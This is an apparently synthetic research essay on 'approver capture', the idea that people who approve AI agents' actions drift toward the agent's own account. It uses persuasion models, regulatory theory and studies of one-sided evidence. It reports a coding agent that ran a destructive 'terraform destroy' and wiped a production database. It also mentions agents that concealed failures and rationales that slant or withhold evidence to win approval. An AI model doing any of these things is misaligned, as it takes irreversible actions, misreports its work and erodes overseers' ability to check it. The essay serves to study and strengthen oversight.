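# Capture of human approvers by AI systems that write their own justifications

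## What approver capture means and how it could be recognised

Approver capture is a systematic shift in a person's judgements toward those of an AI system they oversee, caused by their dependence on the system's own account of its work. The idea comes from regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. AI agents now ask people to approve actions, code changes and reports, and the agent usually writes the explanation they read before approving. If people who work this way for months come to see cases as the agent presents them, their approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Approver capture is a hypothesis, and testing it requires deciding what would count as evidence for it.

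A data loss reported by Fortune (2026) is a small example of the situation. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, his account of the incident, says the agent was deleting resources he believed were newly created when it announced that it would switch to "terraform destroy", a command that removes the cloud infrastructure recorded by a program called Terraform. The agent said that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than using Amazon's command-line tool. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he did not stop it. The command destroyed the live site's network, its services and a database holding years of course data. Fortune traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation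 to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

The agent justified its choice by comparing two ways of deleting, but it didn't say what would be deleted. A list of the resources would have included the database. Framing is this choice of which facts, risks and alternatives an explanation presents, and in what terms. Nothing in the episode suggests malice, and Grigorev mentions no formal request for his consent; he let a running agent continue. But if the command had required his approval, the prompt would have shown him the same two sentences.

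### Who writes what the approver sees

An AI agent, unlike a chatbot, takes actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. This definition excludes programs that only complete lines of code.

An approval step requires a person, the approver, to consent before an agent's proposed action takes effect. The rationale is the agent's written explanation of what it wants to do and why that is acceptable. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a typical arrangement on a platform for scientific computing. Before an agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a job, it can present the proposed action and wait for a yes or no. At the setting "assist", the agent only makes proposals. At "approve", it acts but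 needs confirmation for every job submission and for changes outside the user's project folders. At "autopilot", it acts without asking. The designers let agents read files and logs freely, but they require confirmation for writing to the user's home directory outside the project folders, because an agent could otherwise edit the file that sets its own permissions.

Inspecting the finished code cannot replace reviewing actions before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the resulting code. They surveyed 203 developers and found that how carefully someone reviewed code was a poor guide to how carefully they reviewed actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action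 without close review.

Most of what reaches the approver is the agent's own work. The agent picks the command, describes it, and writes the plan, the running commentary on its reasoning and the closing summary. The exact command or diff (a line-by-line comparison of old and new files) is different because it is what will take effect, however the agent describes it. Many approvers do not examine it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing them to choose several answers. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and a quarter said they concentrated on the command or the title. Because respondents were describing their own diligence, actual review is probably less careful. Developers who look at the change itself do seem to take more care. In the survey by Wu and colleagues,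 those who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including changes to production and database configuration.

Approvers also rely on other evidence instead of examining the change itself. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they used test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

### From regulators to approvers

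A regulated industry can capture its regulator in several ways. Material capture works through self-interest: bribes, the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry, or an agency's dependence on the firms for its funds. Information capture is influence gained by controlling or flooding the information a decision-maker depends on. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes American agencies that receive more submissions than their staff can digest but must by law consider them all, so a party can prevail by wearing its opponents down, without winning the argument. Cultural capture is the influence an industry has when officials come to share its outlook, without bribes or job offers. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) traces it to identity, status and relationships. Officials more readily adopt the positions of people they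 see as their own kind, look up to, or know socially.

An AI agent has no money or jobs to offer, so material capture has only an indirect counterpart, which arises because the approver is often also the user and wants the task finished. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from the approval. The pressure to finish comes from deadlines and employers, though, and would exist even if the agent wrote no rationale.

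Information capture applies almost unchanged to people who approve an AI agent's actions. The approver is worse placed than the regulator in one respect, because an ordinary approval prompt has no opposing party at all. In the rulemakings that Wagner studied, public interest groups at least take part at the start, then drop out as the cost of keeping up rises. The agent can also produce text of any length for almost nothing, and 42% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much to read. Wagner also observes that information capture can overcome officials who are determined to resist it and can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate anything, and both points fit the AI case well.

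It is doubtful whether cultural capture applies to AI agents, since an agent doesn't share a law school or a club with its approver. Fluent, expert-sounding prose might have some of the influence that status has between people, and months of working toward the same goals might produce something like group feeling. Both possibilities are extrapolations from Kwak's mechanisms, which concern relations among human beings.

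Training gives an agent another means of influence. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could result. A tired overseer accepts rationales as long as they are fluent. If the developer then counts those approvals as successes and trains on them, the system drifts toward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without anyone intending it, wherever overseers approve rationales without scrutinising them carefully. Theirs is a position paper, so the loop is a prediction that still needs experimental testing.

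How much of the strict concept of capture should apply to approvers as well as regulators? In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A scholar who alleges capture must therefore give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that move. Carpenter and Moss require this much evidence because they think people diagnose capture far too easily. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the older the federal railroad commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Later writers kept quoting the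 letter as evidence of capture, although it records only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

The definition of approver capture must leave out intent, because it is hard to settle whether an AI system intends anything and the damage does not depend on it. The other requirements have close equivalents. Someone who alleges approver capture needs a standard for what should have been approved, a shift away from that standard in the system's direction, and grounds for thinking the system's account caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between weak and strong capture is also useful here. Under weak capture the public still gains from regulation, though less than it should, while under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Similarly, a weakly captured approver still stops some bad actions, but a strongly captured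 one stops so few that the organisation would be safer without the approval step, because colleagues who trust it relax their own checks.

### What it is not

Several other things can make an approver say yes too often, and from a log of approvals they all look alike.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. For example, a developer might see a failed test but merge the code anyway because the agent marked it as ready. This can happen even when the agent gives no rationale.

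Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that the permissions had worried him at first, but that the requests were all similar and after a while he "stopped caring". The agent's justification hardly matters to someone in this state, who would approve a request without one. His standards may not have changed, and he might refuse the same request if he were rested and had time to think. For that reason, Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

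Approver capture can happen without any false statement, unlike deliberate deception. Reading a hundred rationales can lead an approver to treat rollback plans as a formality, even if every line is accurate. An agent deceives the approver if, for example, it cannot open a file, invents its contents and reports the analysis as complete. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in roughly this way.

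Approver capture is hardest to distinguish from well-founded trust. Suppose a developer checks fifty of an agent's configuration changes against the live system, finds no errors, and looks at the fifty-first less closely. She has good reason to rely more on the agent's judgement, because her evidence came from the live system and not from the agent's description. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in government agencies, suggests tracking how often officials override an AI system's recommendations, and treats an official who never does so as evidence of empty oversight. That seems right for a mediocre system, but a conscientious official might also go months without overriding a very good one. Mitchell and colleagues likewise take a falling rate of disagreement with an agent as a sign of growing acquiescence, not of a better agent, though either could lower the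 rate. They also propose planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches, which is more useful for telling capture from well-founded trust.

These conditions also reinforce one another. A tired approver is more likely to skip the diff and rely on the agent's summary.

### Three tests

The weakest evidence bearing on capture is an effect on a single decision. An experiment could give two groups of approvers the same proposed change and show the agent's rationale to only one group. If, hypothetically, 20% accepted a dangerous database change from the diff alone and 35% accepted it with the rationale attached, the rationale affected the decision. The experimenter has to know which changes are dangerous, because a good rationale also affects decisions by giving approvers information they need. A rise in approvals of sound changes is a benefit, so the experiment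 should measure false approvals, meaning approvals of changes that should have been refused. Even a large rise in false approvals shows only that the rationale misled approvers in that one decision.

Drift, a change in an approver's standards or beliefs over many cases, is a stronger finding. Detecting it requires a fixed yardstick, such as a set of matched cases that approvers judge in their first week and again in their twentieth. Approval rates from ordinary work are not enough, since the agent, the tasks and the approver's energy all change over the same months. Surveys that question people once are not enough either, because they don't track change. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. Drift could explain the gap if people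 relax after seeing that work continues despite problems, but the researchers suggest more simply that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more without looking. The gap remained when they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but this still doesn't show that anyone's standards changed. A third of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues did say they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but that describes their attention, and fatigue would explain it just as well.

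The most demanding test is whether the agent's influence persists once its rationales are removed. Approvers who have worked for months from an agent's rationales review new cases without them, and their decisions are compared with those of colleagues who have always reviewed the changes alone. If the two groups decide alike, the first group depended on the agent's account without adopting its outlook. If the first group still leans the agent's way, even on cases where the agent is wrong, they have adopted its outlook. The test needs cases where the agent is wrong because people also learn true things from a capable system.

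The remedy would depend on the result. An approver who merely depends on the agent needs better information, such as the diff at the top of the page or an account from someone else. If the approver's standards have changed, they may interpret even that information as the agent would. In that case, replacing or retraining the approver would do more good than redesigning the screen.

Kwak concedes that cultural capture among regulators will be impossible to prove in most cases, because an official's beliefs always have several possible explanations, and experiments that could separate them are unlikely to be practical in regulatory policy. Approvers of AI agents are easier to study. A company can randomly choose which approvers see the agent's rationales, mix in cases with known answers, and turn the rationales off for a week.

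The hypothesis draws on economic models of persuasion, experiments on one-sided advice and on people who check machines, records of agents in use, and the long experience of courts and regulators with applicants who present their own case. These lines of work mostly developed separately, and most of the studies address only one of the three tests, usually for a single decision.

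## What formal models predict when the applicant controls the information

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied one-sided advice with models of two players. A sender knows something, or can find it out, and a receiver has to act on what the sender passes on. In an approval step, the sender is the applicant (the party asking for consent) and the receiver is the approver. In these models, the sender has an interest in the outcome. An AI agent has such an interest if its training or instructions favour finishing the task and it needs approval to finish.

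*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into two families. In one, information is verifiable, so the sender can withhold it but cannot lie. In the other, the sender relies on "cheap talk", claims that the sender can make freely and the receiver cannot check. Approval prompts usually mix the two. "This is a routine clean-up" is cheap talk, while an attached diff is verifiable.

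### Claims the approver cannot check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender whose private knowledge is a point on a scale. They found that in equilibrium, where neither the sender nor the receiver could do better by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the scale into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired mistakes in the original proof in a corrigendum, and the theorem stands.

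A small example shows why the approver can't rely on exact reports. Suppose the safety of a change is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the approver wants to grant exactly that much access. The agent's goals favour 0.1 more. For both, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the access granted and the access they want. If the approver believed exact figures, the agent would add 0.1 to each. The approver would learn to subtract it, the agent would add more, and the figures would soon carry no information about safety.

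A cruder report can be stable, such as one in which the agent says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at c. The approver answers with the average of the reported range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". The arrangement is stable if an agent whose case falls exactly on the line gains nothing by switching words. Its preferred access, c + 0.1, must then lie midway between the two answers. Solving c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4 gives c = 0.3. No finer division is stable with a bias of 0.1, and once the bias reaches 0.25 the agent can convey nothing.

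Descriptions tell the approver even less when the decision is yes or no. If an agent benefits from a yes whatever the facts, it will describe every proposal as safe, and a rational approver will ignore the description. The description is informative only if the agent would sometimes prefer a refusal. Developers try to train agents to share their users' goals, so some information probably gets through, but the approver can't tell from the description how much.

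### Evidence the applicant can withhold but not fake

An approver can learn more when the evidence is verifiable. Suppose an agent has run a set of tests and may attach the results or leave them out. If every test passed, it attaches them. An approver who knows that the tests were run therefore takes missing results as a sign that some failed. This gives an agent with a 95% pass rate a reason to attach its results too, because the approver would otherwise assume a lower rate. The same reasoning then applies at 90% and at each lower rate, until only an agent with the worst possible results withholds them, and the approver can infer those results from their absence.

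Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when this reasoning protects a decision-maker. According to the summary in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a sophisticated decision-maker understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they conceal, while an unsophisticated one learns only what someone tells her. The unsophisticated decision-maker benefits from hearing several parties with conflicting interests, since a fact that hurts one of them usually helps another.

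Scepticism helps the approver only if she knows that the agent holds the evidence, because an agent that never ran the tests is just as silent as one that is hiding a failure. She must also know what the agent should disclose. Alexey Grigorev, who lost his database, could have taken the missing list of deletions as a warning only if he had expected a list. A fixed set of required disclosures, such as what a command deletes and whether a backup exists, would make such omissions visible.

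### Choosing what to investigate

An applicant who can neither lie nor hide a result may still choose which investigation to carry out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this choice can help, with the example of a prosecutor who decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must then report everything to the judge. The numbers in that example apply unchanged to an approval step.

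Of every 100 proposals, 30 are sound and 70 are unsound. The approver can't tell them apart unaided, and she accepts anything at least 50% likely to be sound. With no report she refuses everything. Now the agent designs a check. She knows how the check works, and the agent must give her the result. The agent picks a check that all 30 sound proposals pass, along with 3/7 of the unsound ones, which is another 30. A favourable report therefore means that the proposal has a probability of being sound of

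0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

This is just enough, so she approves 60 proposals, half of them wrongly. The agent can't do better, because if the check let more unsound proposals through, a proposal that passed would be less than 50% likely to be sound, and she would go back to refusing.

When she refused all 100 proposals, she was wrong about the 30 sound ones. With the report, she correctly refuses 40 and approves 60, of which 30 are unsound. She is wrong 30 times in 100 either way, so the report doesn't help her, even though it is truthful and she understands it perfectly. A check that separated sound proposals from unsound ones would have removed every error.

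Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of the example hold more generally. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain to be right, and when the sender's report leaves her in any doubt, she is effectively indifferent between two actions. An auditor who sampled only this approver's refusals would find no mistakes, because all her mistakes are approvals. Counting only false approvals would also be misleading, because wrongful refusals fall from 30 to 0 as false approvals rise from 0 to 30. Experiments on rationales therefore have to count both kinds of error.

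The number of unsound proposals approved depends heavily on the approver's threshold. If a false approval is nine times as bad for her as a wrongful refusal, she should require 90% confidence before approving. The agent's best check then passes only one in 21 of the unsound proposals, and she approves about 33 proposals, of which 3.3 are unsound. By her own weighting she still gains nothing, because 3.3 false approvals, each nine times as bad, are as bad as the 30 wrongful refusals she started with.

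But suppose both mistakes are equally bad for her, and she announces the 90% rule anyway and keeps to it. The agent's best reply is the same strict check, and her errors fall from 30 to 3.3. Committing in advance to a tougher standard than she would choose case by case forces the applicant to supply better evidence. She must also refuse a proposal she thinks is 80% likely to be sound, which is hard to keep doing under a deadline. And if no available check can meet the standard, she ends up rejecting sound proposals.

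### Why capture needs a reader who discounts too little

The approver in the example changes her decisions a great deal, but her beliefs are right on average. After a favourable report, which arrives 60% of the time, she puts the chance of soundness at 50%; after an unfavourable one, she puts it at zero. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her belief before the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and show that it is the only limit on what a sender can make a rational receiver believe. An applicant can choose how the approver's beliefs vary around their average, but cannot raise the average itself.

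In this model, the agent therefore cannot capture a fully rational approver who knows how the reports are made. Capture requires an approver who discounts the reports too little. Suppose she believes that unsound proposals pass the agent's check half as often as they really do. The agent can then pass 6/7 of the unsound proposals while she believes it passes 3/7. She approves 90 proposals, 60 of them wrongly, and would do better to ignore the reports.

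| Situation | Approved per 100 | False approvals | Sound proposals refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent's best report, rational approver | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Agent's best report, approver committed to a 90% rule | 33.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Agent's best report, approver who discounts half as much as she should | 90 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Report that separates sound from unsound | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

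*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) includes this difference in a model of an algorithm that selects what to show people, whom it divides into "naive" and "sophisticated" readers. Experiments are needed to tell which kind real approvers resemble, and experiments on one-sided cases suggest that many people discount what they are shown too little.

The reassuring half of the result also depends on the approver knowing how the agent designed its check. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human feedback turns a model's prose into a persuasion signal of the kind Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, because it selects for text that raters like, and raters like text that convinces them the model has complied. But in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver knows the rule that generates the signal, and the sender can't conceal a result. Few approvers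 know what their agent's training rewarded, and an agent might run four checks and mention only the one that passed. A rational approver would trust the reports less for both reasons, but one who doesn't adjust is in the position of the approver with 60 errors.

Many AI approvals start from the opposite default, in which the approver would accept a proposal without a report. If 80 in 100 proposals are sound and the threshold is still 50%, she accepts all 100, including the 20 unsound ones, and the agent gains nothing by informing her. The model therefore predicts an uninformative rationale rather than a slanted one. This may be closer to ordinary work with a good coding agent than the prosecutor's case is.

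Approvers also face bundles of items. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI sender and a human who must judge n yes-or-no items. The human wants to judge as many as possible correctly, and the AI wants as many yeses as possible. If the items are independent, the human gains nothing from the AI's optimal reports, as with a single item. If they are related, a message that makes one item look good may reveal something about another, so the AI can't always promote each one as strongly as it would alone, and the human may benefit. If the human would judge R₀ items correctly without a report, they would judge at most (n + R₀)/2 correctly with one, so the reports can remove no more than half of the human's mistakes. In a six-item example constructed in the paper, the number the human judges correctly rises by about 26%.

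### Approvers who choose not to look

In all these models the approver depends entirely on the report. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, allow the superior to investigate too, at a cost. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and both can raise their odds through effort. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, which is worth αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well his favourite project suits her. Her expected payoff is

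E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort.

The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and his superior isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e, where E is the probability that she is informed and e is the probability that he is. In those cases, even though nobody has misled her, she rubber-stamps his proposals because choosing without information would be worse.

Each extra unit of E is worth (1 − αe)·B to the approver. This is 0.28B when e is 0.9 and α is 0.8, but only about 0.06B if the subordinate improves until e is 0.99 and α is 0.95. A rational approver therefore checks a better agent less. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate in this way. An approver can thus leave proposals unexamined because her trust is well founded, knowing what she is giving up.

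In the model, a superior has one reason to stay out of the way deliberately, because subordinates show less initiative when they expect to be overruled. This probably does not apply to an AI agent. Another result may apply better. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate with information that would make the superior's own investigation easier will withhold it if their interests differ enough, since an informed superior might overrule him. The counterpart in an approval prompt would be a rationale that takes a lot of work to check.

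Rubber-stamping is optimal here partly because the model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing. A command that deletes a live database breaks this assumption. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the possible projects would cause a loss, an uninformed superior can still use her formal authority by withholding consent until the subordinate produces hard evidence that his proposal is not that one. An approver with no time to investigate can therefore still be useful if she demands evidence she can verify and refuses consent without it.

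### Why one investigator makes a poor case for both sides

An investigator who must find the arguments both for and against a proposal may have weak incentives, so the obvious remedy of asking the agent for the arguments against its own proposal may not work well. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why, and *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) sets out a simple version of the argument.

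A decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. An investigator can search for evidence supporting A and for evidence supporting B. Each search costs K and succeeds with probability x. If evidence supports only one policy, the decision-maker adopts it. If evidence supports both or neither, she keeps the status quo. The investigator's pay depends on the decision and not on the evidence, because evidence is hard to describe in a contract beforehand. The investigator therefore earns the same for finding evidence on both sides as for finding none.

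Suppose an investigator who searches one side of a case finds evidence with probability x, and earns a reward if the decision moves either way. If x is 0.6, searching one side gives a 60% chance of the reward. Searching both sides takes more effort and lowers that chance to 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because the decision moves only if exactly one search finds evidence. Tirole shows that when x is above one half, no payment based only on the decision will make a single investigator search both sides. Two advocates solve the problem if each searches one side and receives K/(x(1 − x)) when that side wins and nothing otherwise, where K is the cost of a search. With x at 0.6, each wins 24% of the time, so a payment of about 4.2K just covers that cost.

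An AI agent that has to write a balanced rationale is in the single investigator's position if its training rewards approvals or finished tasks, because any serious objection it finds reduces its reward. The argument therefore depends on what the training rewards. Tirole notes that one investigator would do as well as two if the decision-maker could pay for evidence directly, at K/x for each piece. Governments find this difficult, but AI developers may find it easier, since they can plant flaws in proposals and reward a model for reporting them. Where that works, the theoretical case for a separate critic is weaker.

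Approval also differs from Tirole's example because it is usually a choice between yes and no. For such choices, Beniers and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who leans toward the status quo should hear the argument for change first, and commission a search for objections only if that argument is persuasive. This saves effort on proposals that would fail anyway. It resembles an approval step in which a critic reviews only what the approver is inclined to accept.

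### When opposed advocates fail

Tirole points out that an advocate who finds evidence against his own cause has no incentive to release it, so the status quo can survive merely because one side hid a fact and the other failed to find it. Che and Kartik (2008), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find a similar trade-off with a single adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences but starts from different beliefs. The more their opinions differ, the harder the adviser investigates, but the less he reveals of what he finds. The decision-maker still does best to choose an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat.

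Unequal skill is a more serious problem, as the 30/60 example illustrates. Suppose a critic spots half of the unsound proposals and never raises a false alarm. If the agent keeps its old check, the critic catches 15 of the 30 unsound proposals that pass, which halves the approver's errors to 15. But an agent that anticipates the critic can use a laxer check. It lets 60 unsound proposals through, the critic stops 30, and the approver accepts the other 30 along with the 30 sound ones, so she still makes 30 errors. With these numbers, the critic reduces her errors against an agent that adapts only if it catches more than 4/7 of unsound proposals, about 57%. The critic's benefit therefore depends largely on whether developers keep training the agent on approvals after the critic is added.

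Opposition also requires conflicting interests. Yachbes and Tardos describe work by Collina and colleagues on a person who consults several AI systems, each misaligned in its own way. Competition can serve the person about as well as a perfectly aligned system would if some weighted mixture of the systems' goals comes close to the person's own. If every system is biased toward approval, no mixture will meet this condition. A critic built from the same model as the agent, or trained on the same approvals, might well fail to meet it too. Collusion has much the same effect. Tirole cites a result of Holmström and Milgrom that two agents who can trade favours behave much like one.

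Rivalry between the parties also cannot reveal evidence that neither side has or can discover. A critic working from the same faulty records as Grigorev's agent could have repeated its mistake. Checking the live account would have helped more than a second opinion on the records.

Adding an adviser can even leave the decision-maker worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that this can happen when advisers must pay to disclose verifiable information, because under some conditions each discloses less when the others disclose more. The same problem could arise with AI systems. They produce text with little effort, but verifiable evidence may require a long test run or access to a production system.

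Tirole assumes that the decision-maker somehow makes the right choice given all the information the advocates produce, which he calls a strong assumption. An approver who cannot follow a technical dispute may instead side with the more fluent advocate. A second advocate would then give her more to read without improving her decisions. Only experiments with real judges can show how often that happens.

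## Experiments on people who hear one side of a case

In the models of one-sided advice, an applicant can shift a reader's beliefs on average only if the reader makes too little allowance for the applicant's interest. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much allowance people make, mostly using legal disputes, which have two opposed sides. None of the experiments below involved AI. Most participants were students, but a few studies tested professional auditors, whose work is closer to an approver's.

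### Predicting a jury's vote from one side's arguments

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager called the police on him for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor. The summary began with a background paragraph that contained all the facts, and the arguments for each side added no new ones. The plaintiff's side stressed that the store had allowed such conversations for years, and the defendant's side stressed that the union contract let the manager forbid them.

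Some students read both sides and voted as individual jurors. The rest read the background, either alone or with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. With every case, they read a reminder that the jurors had seen more than they had. The missing arguments were also easy to guess from the background.

The students still leaned toward the side they had read. They also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, where a narrower range means more confidence.

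| Material read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the 90% range | Average error, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Students who read one side were slightly more confident than those who read both. Brenner and colleagues think confidence depends on how consistent the available information is, and a single side's story has no contradictions. Students who read only the defendant's side were as accurate as those who read both, but this was probably luck, because students who read both sides overestimated the plaintiff's support by almost two votes, and the bias from reading only the defendant's side happened to cancel that error.

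The bias was large when the jurors were almost evenly split and small when they were nearly unanimous. If approvers behave similarly, a one-sided rationale will do the most harm when a request is borderline and little harm when it is plainly bad.

The experiment also gives weak evidence of drift. Over the six cases, students with partial information became more confident and those with both sides became less confident, but their predictions showed no effect of case order. Six cases in one sitting are too few to show how an approver would change over months.

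Brenner and colleagues repeated the test with 203 students who watched actors deliver the arguments on video, for nearly four minutes a side. On average, the students predicted 12.6 votes after hearing only the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 after hearing only the defendant's, and 9.9 after hearing both. The gap between the two one-sided groups was 4.9 votes, compared with 2.8 in the written version. Part of the increase comes from the choice of cases, because the video covered only two of the six, and the written arguments had already produced a gap of 3.6 on those two.

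These students predicted strangers' votes and lost nothing if they were wrong, whereas an approver decides for herself whether a change is acceptable and may lose a database if she is wrong. Higher stakes might make her more careful, although deadlines tend to make her less so. The students' task was easier in one respect, because they had all the facts and lacked only some arguments. A rationale can also leave out facts. Approvers therefore probably lean toward the account they read too, but the experiments can't show by how much.

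### Getting people to consider the other side

Telling people that they had heard only one side did not correct the bias, but asking them about the other side's arguments reduced it. In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one-sided arguments for the same two cases. Half of the students first rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between readers of the plaintiff's side and readers of the defendant's side was 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 with it.

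On average, the students who answered the question rated the missing side as only slightly weaker. This suggests that the others had mostly failed to think about the missing side rather than judged it weak. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because students in the first experiment, who were asked no such question, showed a gap of 3.6 on these cases, about half the 7.1 in this one.

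A general reminder to be neutral seems to do less. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes their predictions favoured that side, and the bias did not shrink when they were reminded that prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy. The students were advocates and an approver is supposed to be a judge, but an approver who asked for the work and wants it finished also has a side.

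Asking people for objections to their own answers can also help. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability that it was correct. Calibration is the match between these probabilities and the share of correct answers. People are usually overconfident in such tasks. When they state a probability of 90%, only about 75% of their answers are right.

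In one experiment, 200 volunteers answered one set of questions normally and then a second set with an extra task. One group wrote down the best reason supporting each answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the group that wrote just reasons against their answers became significantly better calibrated. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people already think of such reasons unprompted.

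Surprisingly, writing one reason of each kind did not help. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the objections in this group were often secondary to the supporting reasons, for example only qualifying them. Another 44 people wrote their reasons before choosing an answer and did no better. In a separate experiment, volunteers who listed every reason they could find for and against both answers did become better calibrated. Searching thoroughly for objections therefore helped, as did writing only an objection, but writing one objection beside a justification did little. A rationale that ends with a short paragraph of risks has a similar format, except that the agent writes the objection and the approver only reads it.

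People found it hard to argue against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people asked to write objections because those 11 had written mostly supporting reasons. The improvement was still significant with them included. Even people who wrote objections made limited use of them. In the experiment with full lists, confidence correlated with the strength people assigned to their first reason for the chosen answer (0.66), but not with the strength of their reasons against that answer.

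### Auditors and innocent explanations

An external auditor compares a company's figures with what she would expect and investigates surprises. If the profit margin jumps, she asks the managers why, and they may offer an innocent explanation. They know the business better than she does and want her to sign off the accounts, so they are in much the same position as an agent asking for approval. American professional standards require more evidence than the client's explanation. The Journal of Accountancy's *Biases jeopardize audit quality* explains that discussion with the client doesn't usually provide evidence that the accounts are free of material misstatement.

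Koonce (1990), in *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, asked auditors to judge a possible innocent cause of an unusual change in a client's gross margin. Auditors who explained in writing how this cause could be right came to believe in it more, while those who wrote reasons why it could be wrong came to believe in it less.

The first result differs from that of Koriat and colleagues, who found that writing a supporting reason had no effect. This may be because their volunteers were defending answers they had just chosen, while Koonce's auditors were working out a case for a suggested cause. An approver who has to write down why an agent's proposal is acceptable is more like the auditors, and writing the reasons might make her more inclined to accept it.

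Other people can supply the alternatives instead. *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment* (Chung, 1997) describes an experiment that Heiman published in 1990. Auditors read a client's unaudited financial report and estimated the likelihood that a particular accounting error had distorted three of its ratios. Some then considered five other possible causes that Heiman provided, and lowered their estimates. In a second experiment, the size of the change depended on the number of alternatives the auditors considered, but not on the strength of those alternatives. If approvers respond similarly, a long list of trivial objections could sway them as much as an equally long list of serious ones.

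Lower confidence helps only when the first judgement was wrong, so these results don't show that counter-explanation makes judgements more accurate. Chung tested accuracy directly by having auditors judge a client's inventory balance, argue against their own judgement and then judge again. Auditors whose first judgement was inaccurate became more accurate, while those whose first judgement was accurate became less so.

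The net effect therefore depends on how often the first judgement is wrong. Suppose an approver judges 100 proposals and gets 80 right. If arguing against herself corrects 30% of her mistakes but overturns 10% of her correct judgements, she fixes six decisions and spoils eight. If she had started with 60 right, she would fix twelve and spoil six. These percentages are invented, but they show why a procedure that helps with difficult proposals could do harm on routine ones.

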